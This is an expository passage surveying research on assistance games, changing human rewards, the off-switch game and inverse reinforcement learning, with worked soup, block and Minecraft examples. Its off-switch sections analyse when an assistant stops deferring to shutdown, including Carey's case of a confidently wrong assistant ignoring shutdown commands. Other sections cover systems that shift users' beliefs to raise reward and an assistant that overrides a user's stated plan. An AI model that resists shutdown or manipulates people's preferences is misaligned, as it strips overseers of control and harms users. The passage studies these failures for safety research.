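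To remedy this, Benavoli and colleagues let the human answer that two options are incomparable, and have the assistant learn several utilities. They prove that if the human makes no errors, no alternative dominates deferring, meaning that none is better on every count. They describe this as essentially recovering the earlier results, but it is weaker because it doesn't rule out acting without her. Suppose she keeps the status quo whenever the proposal isn't better on every count, as their model assumes. Deferring then leads to tomato soup, with scores of 5 and 6, and acting at once leads to onion soup, with scores of 8 and 3. Neither dominates the other, so acting without her is no more of a mistake than deferring. Benavoli and colleagues have the assistant take no action when its options are incomparable, but the designer has to add that rule separately. If the human does make errors and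 the assistant is certain of her utilities, some alternative always dominates deferring, just as deferring was never optimal in the earlier results.

### Objectives that change

Everything so far assumes that the person's preferences stay the same while the assistant works. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop that assumption. In their model the human has reward parameters $\theta_t$ at each step, and the assistant's action affects not only the next state but also $\theta_{t+1}$. The parameters cover anything that bears on how the person evaluates an action, including beliefs and moods. Each value of θ comes with its own reward function $R_\theta$. (The film viewer who had yet to discover a taste for thrillers is a different case, since that viewer's true reward stayed fixed.)

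A person's reward function may change over time, and with it what the assistant should do. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous when no policy is optimal under all the reward functions that the person could come to have. In their example, Bob uses a system that can show him conspiracy theories. At first he dislikes them and wants the system never to show them, even if he later becomes a believer. If he does become a believer, he wants the system always to show them, even if he later stops believing. When the system doesn't show them, he returns to his original views.

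One natural answer is to count each moment by the preferences Bob has at that moment. Carroll and colleagues call this the real-time reward:

$$\sum_{t} R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

The first conspiracy theory gives a reward of −100, because Bob still dislikes it, and each later one gives 100. If doing nothing gives 0, showing conspiracy theories for $T$ steps gives a total of $100(T-2)$, so for more than two steps the best policy is to turn Bob into a believer. With an unlimited horizon and a constant discount, the same holds for any discount factor above 0.5. The system can follow this policy without intending to manipulate Bob, because his changing taste is part of the environment and the policy with the highest total reward happens to change it.

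Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning come close to this case, because their reward is usually a click or some other sign of engagement from the user as they are at that moment. A shorter horizon helps in Bob's case, since over a single step the system would leave him alone. But Carroll and colleagues show that shortening the horizon can create incentives for other kinds of influence.

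Another answer is to evaluate every moment by the preferences Bob had at the start, which gives the initial reward $\sum_t R_{\theta_0}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$. The system then never shows Bob conspiracy theories if he starts out disliking them, but if he starts out as a believer, it shows them forever and he remains one. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. On one reading, it happens when engineers fit a reward model to a person's judgements and then train an agent on it. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot whose user, Charlie, endorses unhealthy patterns of thought when the engineers fit the model. The chatbot keeps encouraging those patterns, though Charlie might have come to question them.

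The initial reward can also favour changing someone in a way they will later judge to be worse. In a case that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his assistant could motivate him to, and once he lives as a poet he will dislike it. If the assistant goes by his present ambition, it should push him into that life and keep him there.

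One could also let the person judge at the end, but that judgment may conflict with what they originally wanted. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. She then asks it to forget that and order fast food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction may have learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than reminding her of her plans. In the end, Alice is content with how she eats and endorses what the assistant did, though this would have horrified her when she made the first request.

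Adding θ to the state worked for the two soups. Here it would let the reward for showing Bob a conspiracy theory depend on what he currently believes, but somebody would still have to choose the number for each belief. The structure of the problem isn't enough to make that choice, because the same rewards and transitions could also describe a man who hates his first run, loves running once he is used to it, and loses the taste for it when he stops. Most people would be glad if an assistant got him started. Carroll and colleagues take cases like this as a sign that the right objective may depend on facts that the formal model leaves out.

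They compare eight ways of choosing whose reward counts, and find that each one either leads to influence that seems undesirable or is so cautious that in many settings the only optimal behaviour is to do nothing. One cautious option rewards influence only when it is unambiguously desirable. This resembles the rule for incomplete preferences, but it considers a person's possible future selves instead of taste and health. Under such a rule, the runner's assistant could not encourage him, because his current self, who has never run, would score the first run badly. It is also not always obvious what counts as doing nothing. If Bob already believes conspiracy theories, a system would change his mind by no longer showing them to him, but would keep him as he is by continuing.

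## Assistance games, in which only the human knows the reward

Assistance games model the mildest kind of unspecified objective, in which the assistant lacks only the parameters θ of the human's reward function and has to infer them from what she does. The model assumes that her objective is complete and stable, so it doesn't cover people who can't rank two options or people whose tastes the assistant might change.

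### The rules of the game

*A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern et al., 2014) describes an early version of the assistance game. In its hidden-goal problems, an assistant helps a person reach a goal state but cannot observe which state that is. The model treats the person as part of the environment, so it gives her no reason to make her goal easier to infer.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made the human a second player. Their game, which later papers usually call an assistance game, has these parts:

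- a set of states $S$, which both players can see
- a set of actions for the human, $A^H$, and another for the assistant, $A^R$
- probabilities for the next state, given the current state and both actions
- a set $\Theta$ of possible reward parameters, and a reward function $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$
- a prior over the starting state and θ, which both players know
- a discount factor γ

At the start, chance draws θ from the prior and only the human sees it. At every step each player chooses an action and then sees what the other did. Both earn the same reward, though the assistant's policy can't depend on the amount, because that would give θ away. A solution is a pair of policies that maximises

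$$J(\pi^H, \pi^R) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\right]$$

The assistant maximises the human's reward throughout, and only its estimate of that reward improves. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that watches someone make coffee. The robot should learn that she wants coffee, but it should not start wanting coffee itself. The game needs no added bonus for teaching or learning, because both players gain when the assistant knows more about θ.

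In the kitchen example, the assistant gave onion soup a probability of 0.7 and could earn at most 7 by cooking at once. Suppose instead that the human moves first. She fetches an onion if she wants onion soup and a tomato if she wants tomato soup, and then the assistant cooks. It makes the right soup every time and earns 10, so seeing her action is worth 3. Waiting for her to say what she wanted earned only 6, because the delay reduced the reward by 4. Here the assistant learns what she wants without that delay, because she was going to fetch the ingredient anyway.

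Most actions are more ambiguous. Suppose tomato soup also needs onions, and a person who wants it is equally likely to fetch either ingredient first. If she fetches an onion first, the probability that she wants onion soup rises only to 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.15), or about 0.82. The assistant makes onion soup and is wrong on the 15% of evenings when she wanted tomato soup but fetched an onion first, so the expected reward is 8.5. She can bring it back to 10 by always fetching a tomato first when she wants tomato soup. The order makes no difference to her own cooking, but it lets the assistant infer which soup she wants.

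### Why the game is hard to solve

When two players hold different information, each has to reason about what the other knows, and general algorithms for such problems take doubly exponential time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that assistance games are easier because θ is the only private information. They reduced the game to a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which a single agent cannot see the whole state and acts on a belief, which is a probability for each possible state.

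The single agent is an imaginary coordinator who sees everything except θ. At each step it gives the assistant an action and the human a rule, such as "fetch an onion if you want onion soup and a tomato if you want tomato soup". The human then follows the rule for her own θ. The POMDP has $|S| \cdot |\Theta|$ hidden states, and for any pair of policies in the game the coordinator has a policy that earns the same return. It follows that some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the assistant's belief about θ, so the assistant need not remember the whole history.

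The difficulty is now the number of rules. A rule assigns a human action to each possible θ, so there are $|A^H|^{|\Theta|}$ rules, and the coordinator must combine each with every assistant action. With three human actions (onion, tomato or nothing) and two soups, there are 9 rules, but with ten soups there are 59,049.

*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presents a method that avoids searching through the rules. The human knows θ, so once an algorithm has fixed how the assistant would reply to each of her actions, it can compute her best action directly. The planner then only has to choose among the assistant's actions. In a cooking game with two ingredients and three recipes, the standard exact method took 395 seconds and the new one took 0.11 seconds. With four recipes, the standard method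 ran out of memory, while the new one solved the game with six recipes in about 0.3 seconds. The method also allows for a human who makes mistakes, such as a Boltzmann-rational one, provided her choices depend on how good each action is for her.

A fast solver can compute the optimal pair, which is the best the human and the assistant could do if they agreed on their conventions before the human learned θ. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that such agreement is infeasible, since engineers can program the assistant but not the human. In practice, an assistant's gains depend on whether people act in ways it can interpret.

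### Teaching and interpretation

The usual way to learn a reward from behaviour assumes that the human acts as an expert working alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a game about office supplies to show that this is generally not her best policy. The human makes two items, and then the assistant makes either 50 paperclips and 50 staples or 90 of one kind. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple 1 − θ, where θ is from 0 to 1.

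Suppose θ is 0.49, so that she likes staples slightly better. An expert working alone would make two staples, for a reward of 1.02. An assistant that expects expert behaviour would conclude only that θ is below 0.5, act on the average of that range, 0.25, and make 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she earns 1.00, but the assistant concludes that she values the two about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 on her own move and gains 4.1 from the assistant's. In the optimal solution, she makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55.

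In the cooking game of Malik and colleagues, the human wants either a sandwich or tomato soup, and both need meat and bread. A human who ignores the assistant often starts with one of these shared ingredients, which leaves the assistant unsure which meal she wants. In the optimal solution, she prepares tomatoes if she wants soup and does nothing if she wants a sandwich. Doing nothing would be a waste if she were alone, but here the assistant can infer that she wants a sandwich, because she would have prepared tomatoes for soup. The optimal pair made the right meal every time, while the pair in which the human acted as if alone failed up to half the time, depending on the number of recipes.

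Teaching isn't always enough if the assistant doesn't expect it. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives an example with toy blocks. Two blocks are already stacked. The human adds one block, then the assistant adds another. A wide shape needs both new blocks beside the stack, and a tall shape needs one beside it and one on top. Each correct block earns 1 and each wrong one loses 1.

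A literal assistant assumes that the human builds as if she were alone. If she wants the wide shape, she must place her block beside the stack. If she wants the tall one, either place will do, and the assistant expects each with probability one half. Let $b$ be its prior probability for the wide shape. After it sees a block beside the stack, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{wide} \mid \text{beside}) = \frac{b}{b + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-b)} = \frac{2b}{1+b}$$

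This is an upper limit, because it already assumes that she makes no mistakes. A prior of 0.25 rises only to 0.4, so the assistant still thinks the tall shape is more likely and puts its own block on top. If she places her block on top instead, the assistant becomes certain that she wants the tall shape and puts its block beside the stack, so she gets the tall shape either way. The same happens for any prior below one third. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call such an assistant incorrigible, because the human has no action that would correct it.

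Their remedy adds two steps of reasoning. They first imagine a human who anticipates the literal assistant, and they assume this assistant chooses somewhat randomly, favouring the placement that looks better to it. With a prior of 0.25 and their standard amount of randomness, the assistant would place a second block beside the stack about 40% of the time if the first was placed there, and a second block on top about 12% of the time if the first was on top. The human's expected rewards are then as follows.

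| Her block | If she wants the wide shape | If she wants the tall shape |
|---|---|---|
| Beside the stack | 0.80 | 1.20 |
| On top | −0.24 | 1.76 |

So she places her block beside the stack if she wants the wide shape, and on top if she wants the tall one. The assistant that Lazarski and Fernández Fisac deploy, which they call pragmatic, assumes that the human reasons this way. When it sees a block beside the stack, it concludes that she wants the wide shape and completes it, however low the prior probability of that shape was.

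Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning solves the whole game exactly if the game is "action-separable". When the human anticipates the literal assistant, every goal must have best actions that are not also best for another goal. Signalling with those actions must also lose no reward compared with a team in which the assistant knew the goal from the start. The blocks qualify because a person who wants the tall shape loses nothing by placing the top block first. The office supplies do not, because teaching reduces the reward by 0.02 at θ = 0.49. The algorithm checks the conditions before it returns a solution, and its running time grows only in proportion to the number of goals and of each player's actions. They leave open the case in which one action is best for several goals, so that it narrows down the possible goals without identifying one.

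The proof also assumes a human who never misses even a small advantage. If the imagined literal assistant has a tenth of the randomness, the right first block gains her only about 0.04 in either case, which a real person might not notice. Suppose she doesn't teach, and when she wants the tall shape she puts her block beside the stack half the time. The pragmatic assistant then builds the wrong shape in 0.75 × 0.5, or 37.5%, of games. The literal assistant, which always builds the tall shape here, is wrong in only 25%. The pragmatic assistant does better only if she puts her block beside the stack in fewer than a third of the games in which she wants the tall shape.

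Lazarski and Fernández Fisac acknowledge that others have raised this kind of worry. They reply that a pragmatic assistant is more responsive to what the human does even when its model of her is inaccurate. In the block game, she can get either shape from the pragmatic assistant once she knows how it interprets her actions, but she can't do this with the literal one, however hard she tries. They report no study with people. In simulations with four recipes, Malik and colleagues found that the pair made the right meal more than 90% of the time when the human taught, even if she made random errors. When she didn't teach, the figure was about 70% without errors and 40% with them. They also ran a pilot study, which they call very preliminary, and found some signs that people do teach a robot in this way.

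When an assistant serves several humans, they can have an incentive to mislead it rather than teach it. If one guest wants onion soup and the other wants tomato, and the assistant maximises the sum of their rewards, each gains by exaggerating their preference. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) uses a theorem from voting theory to show that this problem is general. If the demonstrations matter little to people compared with what the assistant does afterwards, a deterministic procedure can give everyone a best strategy that doesn't depend on what the others do only if it allows just two possible outcomes or lets one person decide. The incentive to mislead is weaker when people bear the consequences of their own demonstrations, for example when guests have to eat the soup they choose while demonstrating their preferences.

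### Building houses in Minecraft

Until recently, researchers had solved only assistance games with a handful of possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built one with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. A human and an assistant build a house together in a simplified version of the video game Minecraft, on a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 positions, but only the human can see the plan. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns 1 point, and each incorrect one loses 1. The assistant can help with some tasks, such as digging out a foundation, with little knowledge of the plan, but it needs to know a lot about the plan to help with decoration.

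Laidlaw and colleagues first fixed a model of the human, a neural network trained to imitate five people over 18 recorded sessions. With the human fixed, finding the best assistant is again a POMDP. They then tried PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm that adjusts a policy directly from the rewards it earns. PPO could build a house when given the plan, but as an assistant it learned to do almost nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues attribute this to noise in the reward, which depends on the human's actions as well as the assistant's and is sometimes negative even for a sensible guess. Early in training, the clearest pattern in the rewards is that placing blocks tends to lose points.

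They got slightly better results by rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks and adding a loss term that encouraged correct placements. But they warn that an assistant rewarded only for its own blocks is no longer solving the assistance game, and may gain by keeping the human from placing blocks so that it can place them itself.

Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates predicting the goal from choosing an action. It extends AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. That search needs to know the reward and the next state, and in an assistance game both depend on things the assistant cannot see. AssistanceZero therefore trains one network, which reads the history of play, to produce four outputs:

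- a probability for each of the assistant's next actions
- an estimate of the return from here on
- a probability for each type of block at every position in the finished house
- a prediction of the human's next action

During the search, the program samples the human's replies from its prediction and averages the reward over the houses it considers possible. After each batch of games, training moves the action probabilities towards the choices the search made, and the estimated return towards the return that followed. It trains the other two outputs, which predict the house plan and the human's actions, with a log loss against the real plan and actions.

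| Assistant | Human actions | Share of house completed | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 70.8% | – |
| Best PPO version | 191 | 74.1% | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 158 | 79.8% | 27.0% |

The figures are averages over 1,000 games with houses that the assistants had not seen in training, and the actions are those of the simulated human. AssistanceZero did just as well when it chose actions using only its network, without searching, so extra computation during play doesn't explain its lead over PPO. For the final version, Laidlaw and colleagues switched to a human model that combined imitation with planning, because it built at about the speed of real people. With that model, AssistanceZero reduced the number of human actions from 245 to 179, while an assistant trained to imitate a human helper reduced it only to 241.

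Sixteen people then each built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the imitation-trained assistant, with AssistanceZero, and with an experienced human player who couldn't see the plan, in varying order. Nobody knew which assistant was which. Participants rated the helpfulness of the imitation-trained assistant at 1.7 out of 5 on average, AssistanceZero at 3.1 and the human helper at 4.0, on a scale starting at 1. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. After a player broke one or two wrong blocks, it would often remove the others.

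The study had only 16 participants, and Laidlaw and colleagues did not compare their method with full training on human preference judgements, partly because it is hard to say whether a single step left or up was helpful. The result still counters the complaint that assistance games work only for toy problems. But each player could see the finished house on screen as a transparent blueprint, and the assistant had trained on houses from the same collection. The objective was therefore fully specified, though hidden from the assistant, and it was of a kind the assistant had trained on. The experiment didn't test objectives of other kinds.

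### The off switch

An assistant that is unsure of θ has a reason to let the human stop it, because her decision to stop it is evidence about θ. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) study this with an assistant that can act at once, switch itself off for a reward of 0, or defer to the human, much the same three options that Benavoli and colleagues give their assistant. The human knows the action's value to her, $U$, but the assistant doesn't.

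Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −8 with probability 0.4. Acting at once yields 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 8 = 2.8 on average. If the assistant defers to a human who always chooses correctly, she allows the action when it is worth 10 and presses the switch when it is worth −8, so deferring yields 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. The assistant therefore gains 3.2 by leaving the switch alone, which equals the expected loss she prevents, 0.4 × 8.

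Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this holds for any belief about $U$. With a human who always chooses correctly, the advantage of deferring over the better of the two alternatives is

$$\Delta = \min\{\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid U>0]\,P(U>0),\;\; \mathbb{E}[-U \mid U<0]\,P(U<0)\,\}$$

This is never negative, because free information about the human's reward can't make a rational assistant worse off. The same reasoning applied when the assistant watched her fetch an ingredient. It is positive whenever the assistant thinks the action could be either good or bad.

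The result depends on the link between her choice and $U$. If the switch went off at random, say because lightning struck it, a shutdown would carry no information and deferring could never beat the best alternative. Real people fall somewhere in between. Suppose the human chooses wrongly with probability ε, whichever value the action has. Deferring then yields

$$0.6 \times 10\,(1-\varepsilon) - 0.4 \times 8\,\varepsilon = 6 - 9.2\,\varepsilon$$

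This falls to 2.8, the value of acting at once, when ε is about 0.35. If she errs more often than that, the assistant does better by going ahead without her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a slightly different model, in which she errs more often when little is at stake, and find the same trade-off between her errors and the assistant's uncertainty. They consider some refusals to defer acceptable, and give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to offer the child an off switch.

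### Objections to the off-switch result

One objection is that the incentive to defer disappears as the assistant learns. Writers on AI safety call this the problem of fully updated deference. Keep the same two payoffs and let the probability that the action is good rise:

| Probability that the action is good | Act at once | Defer to a human who never errs | Error rate at which deferring stops paying |
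|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2.8 | 6 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 8.2 | 9 | 0.08 |
| 0.99 | 9.82 | 9.9 | 0.008 |

At 0.99 confidence, the assistant stops deferring if the human makes one mistake in a hundred, or if the time lost by asking her reduces the reward by more than 0.08. When the assistant is certain, as in the results of Benavoli and colleagues, any chance of human error makes it stop deferring. Such an assistant therefore has less reason to leave the off switch working as it learns her preferences better.

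Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that an assistant may know the human's utility function exactly and still lack a fact about the world that she has. It may be certain that she wants onion soup without knowing that the onions are rotten, so it still learns something when she reaches for the off switch. They do not rely on the reply that an assistant which knows what she wants needs no off switch. Their argument works as long as she knows something relevant that the assistant doesn't, so it is weakest for an assistant that observes much more than she does.

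*Human Control* (2023) proves that the assistant in an assistance game always shuts down when an attentive human would ask it to, if four conditions hold. The assistant can infer from its observations the hidden quantity that bears on her decision, it knows everything else she has observed, it fully controls whether it shuts down, and she never asks for a shutdown when none is needed. Under these conditions, a request for shutdown means that shutdown is better, so the assistant has no reason to resist. The last condition rules out unnecessary requests, the kind of mistake that makes a confident assistant ignore her.

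A more serious objection is that the assistant may be confident and wrong. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows that a programmer's error in the parameterised reward function can remove the incentive to follow shutdown commands. Suppose an action is worth −8 to the human, but the designers left out whatever makes it harmful, so the assistant thinks it is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and +2 with probability 0.4. The assistant expects 6.8 from acting at once and 6.46 from deferring to a human who errs 5% of the time. Deferring looks worse because the action is good under every hypothesis the assistant considers, so it expects her to stop the action only by mistake. It therefore acts without deferring, and the human loses 8.

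Watching her for longer doesn't help, as with any reward function that leaves something out. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each θ by how probable that θ makes the evidence, so a θ whose prior probability is zero can never gain any. If she repeatedly reaches for the switch, the assistant can only conclude that she makes a lot of mistakes.

Carey concludes that shutdown should not depend on the whole prior and reward function being right. He prefers a system that obeys under weaker assumptions, such as that one small, verified module works correctly, though he also describes difficulties with the simple ways of building this into an agent that learns values. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) still relies on uncertainty. It leaves open whether designers could choose priors that favour deferring, and what happens when the exchange repeats.

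*Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) partly answers this problem. It compares an assistant that follows every order with assistants that estimate θ from the orders and then do what seems best for the human. With a good enough model, estimating θ serves her better than blind obedience, because the assistant can disregard her mistakes. This remains true when the model includes features she doesn't care about. But the paper also finds that errors in the model can easily reduce both obedience and value. A safer assistant ignores the prior and acts on the θ that makes her orders most probable. It is more likely than any other to obey her first order, and it performs well even when its assumption about how rational she is is wrong. It still has to pick θ from the set the designers wrote down, so it doesn't remove Carey's problem.

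In the meantime, the paper recommends approximations that err on the side of obedience. How much reward this gives up depends on how often the human is wrong. In the example with payoffs of +10 and −8, an assistant that always defers to someone who is wrong 40% of the time earns an average of 2.32 per decision, 0.48 less than the 2.8 it would earn by acting at once. If the assistant's model leaves out the harm, the human loses 8 each time the harm occurs.

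## Inferring a reward from human choices

In an assistance game, the assistant learns what the human wants by watching what she does. This is a case of inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward function that would explain a person's behaviour. It is called inverse because ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for a good policy. An assistant that only copied how a person cooks would cook no better than she does, and it might not know what to do in a kitchen with different equipment. If it inferred her reward function instead, it could use that to choose actions in the new kitchen.

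The simplest methods assume that the person acts optimally. Every reward function that makes her policy optimal is then a candidate, and there are always many. If a cook always picks onions over tomatoes, onions may be worth 10 and tomatoes 0, or 7 and 6. Both may also be worth nothing, since any choice would then be optimal.

Part of the ambiguity about a human's reward comes from watching her in only one environment, and an assistant can reduce it by changing the environment. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2022) models a human who walks through a maze to a target that the assistant doesn't know, while the assistant decides which doors to unlock. The assistant commits to a plan, the human sees it and responds, and her response to each new layout rules out more reward functions.

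The same approach works in the kitchen. Suppose onion soup is worth $x$ and tomato soup $y$, both positive, and each step of delay multiplies the reward by 0.9. The assistant puts the onions two steps further away than the tomatoes, and the cook still fetches them, so $0.9^2x \ge y$. When the onions are three steps further away, she takes the tomatoes, so $0.9^3x \le y$. Tomato soup is therefore worth between 73% and 81% as much as onion soup. In experiments with mazes and randomly generated problems, Kleine Büning and colleagues found that an assistant that chose its policy to make the human's choices more informative estimated the reward much more accurately than one that learned from a fixed environment, as is standard.

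But the calculation assumes that the cook discounts by exactly 0.9 a step and never makes a mistake. If she went to the far cupboard out of habit, the range would be wrong.

### People who sometimes choose the worse option

The usual way to allow for mistakes is to assume that people are Boltzmann-rational. The probability that a person takes action $a$ in state $s$ is then

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\bigl(\beta\, Q(s,a)\bigr)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\bigl(\beta\, Q(s,a')\bigr)}$$

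where $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking $a$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. The rationality parameter β sets how reliably she picks the better option. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she comes close to always choosing the best. Economists and psychologists have used this rule since the 1950s.

Suppose someone takes onions 70% of the time and tomatoes 30%, and that this single choice settles the reward. Dividing one probability by the other and taking logarithms gives

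$$\beta\,(r_{\text{onion}} - r_{\text{tomato}}) = \ln\frac{0.7}{0.3} \approx 0.85$$

If β is 1, onions are worth 0.85 more to her than tomatoes. If β is 2, the difference is only 0.42. If β is −1, meaning she systematically chooses against her own interest, the difference is −0.85, so she would rather have tomatoes. Her choices depend only on the product of β and the reward difference, so observing more of them would not determine either value separately.

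Engineers often set β to 1, which rescales the inferred reward if the true β is different. This is harmless when the assistant only ranks her options, but it matters when the assistant has to compare the inferred reward with a known value. If fetching onions carries a penalty of 0.6, the trip is worthwhile when β is 1 but not when it is 2.

A more serious difficulty is that people's mistakes are not random. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy*, discuss earlier work on simulated people who choose among vegetarian cafés, noodle shops and doughnut stores. Some are inconsistent over time, so a nearby doughnut store diverts them from their plans. If such a person sets out for the café but buys doughnuts on 70% of the days when she passes the store, a Boltzmann model fitted to her choices assigns doughnuts the higher reward,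 and more observations only strengthen that inference.

The earlier work inferred a person's reward and how they make decisions at the same time. It considered six types of person, who differed in whether they were inconsistent, whether they knew they were, and whether they knew which restaurants were open. This worked fairly well, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that none of the six types chose against their own interest. Even with only these six types, some conclusions left two explanations open, such as "either her choices are very noisy or she doesn't foresee the temptation".

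### Separating what someone wants from how she decides

Armstrong and Mindermann ask what an observer could conclude without any such shortlist. They describe a person by a pair $(p, R)$, where $R$ is her reward function and $p$, the planner, turns a reward function into behaviour, including all her biases and mistakes. The observer knows her policy $\pi$ completely, so it can already predict everything she will do. It looks for pairs with $p(R) = \pi$.

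Take a cook who makes onion soup every evening except Friday, when she opens a tin of tomato soup. At least four accounts fit.

| How she decides | What she wants |
|---|---|
| Picks the best option, except when she is tired on Fridays | Onion soup every evening |
| Always picks the best option | Exactly what she does, on every evening |
| Always picks the worst option | Anything except what she does |
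| Does the same whatever the rewards are | Nothing in particular |

All four accounts predict the same soup on every evening, so no observation of her cooking could favour one over another, although most people would choose the first. Any reward function can be paired with a planner that fits her behaviour, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and outputs π.

The observations therefore cannot protect an assistant from a large mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any policy's worst-case regret, over the reward functions that fit the observations, is at least half the largest regret that any policy could have. The proof pairs each reward function with its negative. Suppose the cook wants either onion or tomato soup, and the soup she wants is worth 1, the other −1, and waiting 0. An assistant that makes onion soup falls short by 2 if she wanted tomato. An assistant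 that waits, which it could do without watching her, falls short by 1 in either case, exactly half the maximum.

Theorems of this kind, known as no-free-lunch theorems, usually lose their force once one prefers simple explanations to complicated ones. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that simplicity does not help here. They measure the complexity of an account by the length of the shortest computer program that expresses it, and argue as follows:

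1. Every account that fits must reproduce her behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program that does so.
2. The last three accounts in the table add only a few lines to that program. For the second, the reward is 1 for whatever the program outputs and 0 for anything else.
3. The first account also specifies when she makes mistakes and how much they cost her. If that takes more than a few lines, the first account is longer than the other three.
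4. Reversing the sign of the reward and making the planner reverse it back adds almost nothing. So simplicity can't distinguish a person who wants onion soup from one who wants the opposite and plans perversely.

The third step is the weakest, and Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that it fails if some short program can work out her mistakes from her behaviour. Such a program might exist, because the shortest program for her cooking could itself work by calculating what a sometimes tired lover of onion soup would do. Describing her mistakes would then add almost no length. But the other three accounts would still be only a few lines longer than that program, so the sensible account would be about as long as they are, and the fourth step would still apply.

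The observer therefore needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which it can't get from behaviour. Their example is a contestant in a spelling competition who gets a letter wrong, curses, calls herself an idiot and looks at the floor. Without such an assumption, the observer just has more actions to explain. But if it assumes that expressions of shame or regret show that something has gone wrong by the person's own standards, it can conclude that she wanted to spell the word correctly. In the same way, a cook who sighs over her tinned soup on Friday gives the observer a reason to prefer the first account.

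Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a small set of such assumptions would be enough. People largely agree about which behaviour is irrational, in themselves and in others, and a learning system could start from that agreement. Simplicity would also become useful again, because assuming that most embarrassment means the same thing is simpler than giving each case its own meaning.

People may express regret only to be polite or to avoid blame, so the observer needs to know when to believe them. Each exception makes the assumption more complicated, so simplicity helps less. An assistant must also not treat the absence of regret as the goal, since it could achieve that by keeping the cook from noticing her mistakes. No experiment on behaviour alone can show that the chosen assumptions are right, because they are part of what defines her reward.

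If an assistant correctly separates a person's reward from how she makes decisions, but can also change how she decides, it will still earn more of that reward by overriding her when she isn't fully rational. Armstrong and Mindermann note that their model doesn't yet account for self-determination, which is the obvious objection to overriding her.

### Judging behaviour by its reward or by its regret

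In practice, engineers pick a human model and work with it, so it matters how well the model fits. Much of the data now comes from people who compare two short stretches of behaviour, as in the experiments of Christiano and colleagues. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, call the Bradley–Terry formula from those experiments the partial-return model, because it assumes that people favour the stretch with more reward in it. For two stretches $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ of equal length, it is the same as

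$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \operatorname{logistic}\Bigl(\sum_{\sigma_1} r - \sum_{\sigma_2} r\Bigr), \qquad \operatorname{logistic}(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Knox and colleagues propose that people judge the decisions instead. Let $V^*(s)$ be the expected return from state $s$ under the best policy, and $Q^*(s,a)$ the expected return from taking $a$ first and following the best policy afterwards. The regret of a stretch adds up what each action gave away:

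$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_{t}\bigl[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\bigr]$$

$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \operatorname{logistic}\bigl(\text{regret}(\sigma_2) - \text{regret}(\sigma_1)\bigr)$$

The two models make different predictions even in a simple task. A robot loses 1 point for every step until it reaches a goal. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in the other it takes two steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the partial-return model predicts that people will choose each one half the time. The first clip has a regret of 0, while the second has a regret of 4 because the robot has wasted two steps and needs two more to get back. The regret model therefore predicts that people will choose the first clip 98% of the time.

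The models also predict different choices when chance affects the outcome. Suppose a safe action earns 0, while a gamble has an even chance of winning a prize or losing 10. The gamble is worth taking if the prize is 11 but not if it is 9. Someone who judges clips by their reward, and never errs, ranks the win first, the safe action second and the loss last with either prize, so the assistant can't tell from her answers whether she would want it to gamble. Someone who judges by regret prefers both gambling clips to the safe one when the prize is 11, even the clip that ends in a loss, and prefers the safe clip when the prize is 9.

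Under the partial-return model, we could in principle infer the size of the prize from how often she makes random errors. But with β = 1, she would choose the safe clip over the win about once in 60,000 comparisons for a prize of 11, and about once in 8,000 for a prize of 9. No one collects enough comparisons to detect the difference between these rates.

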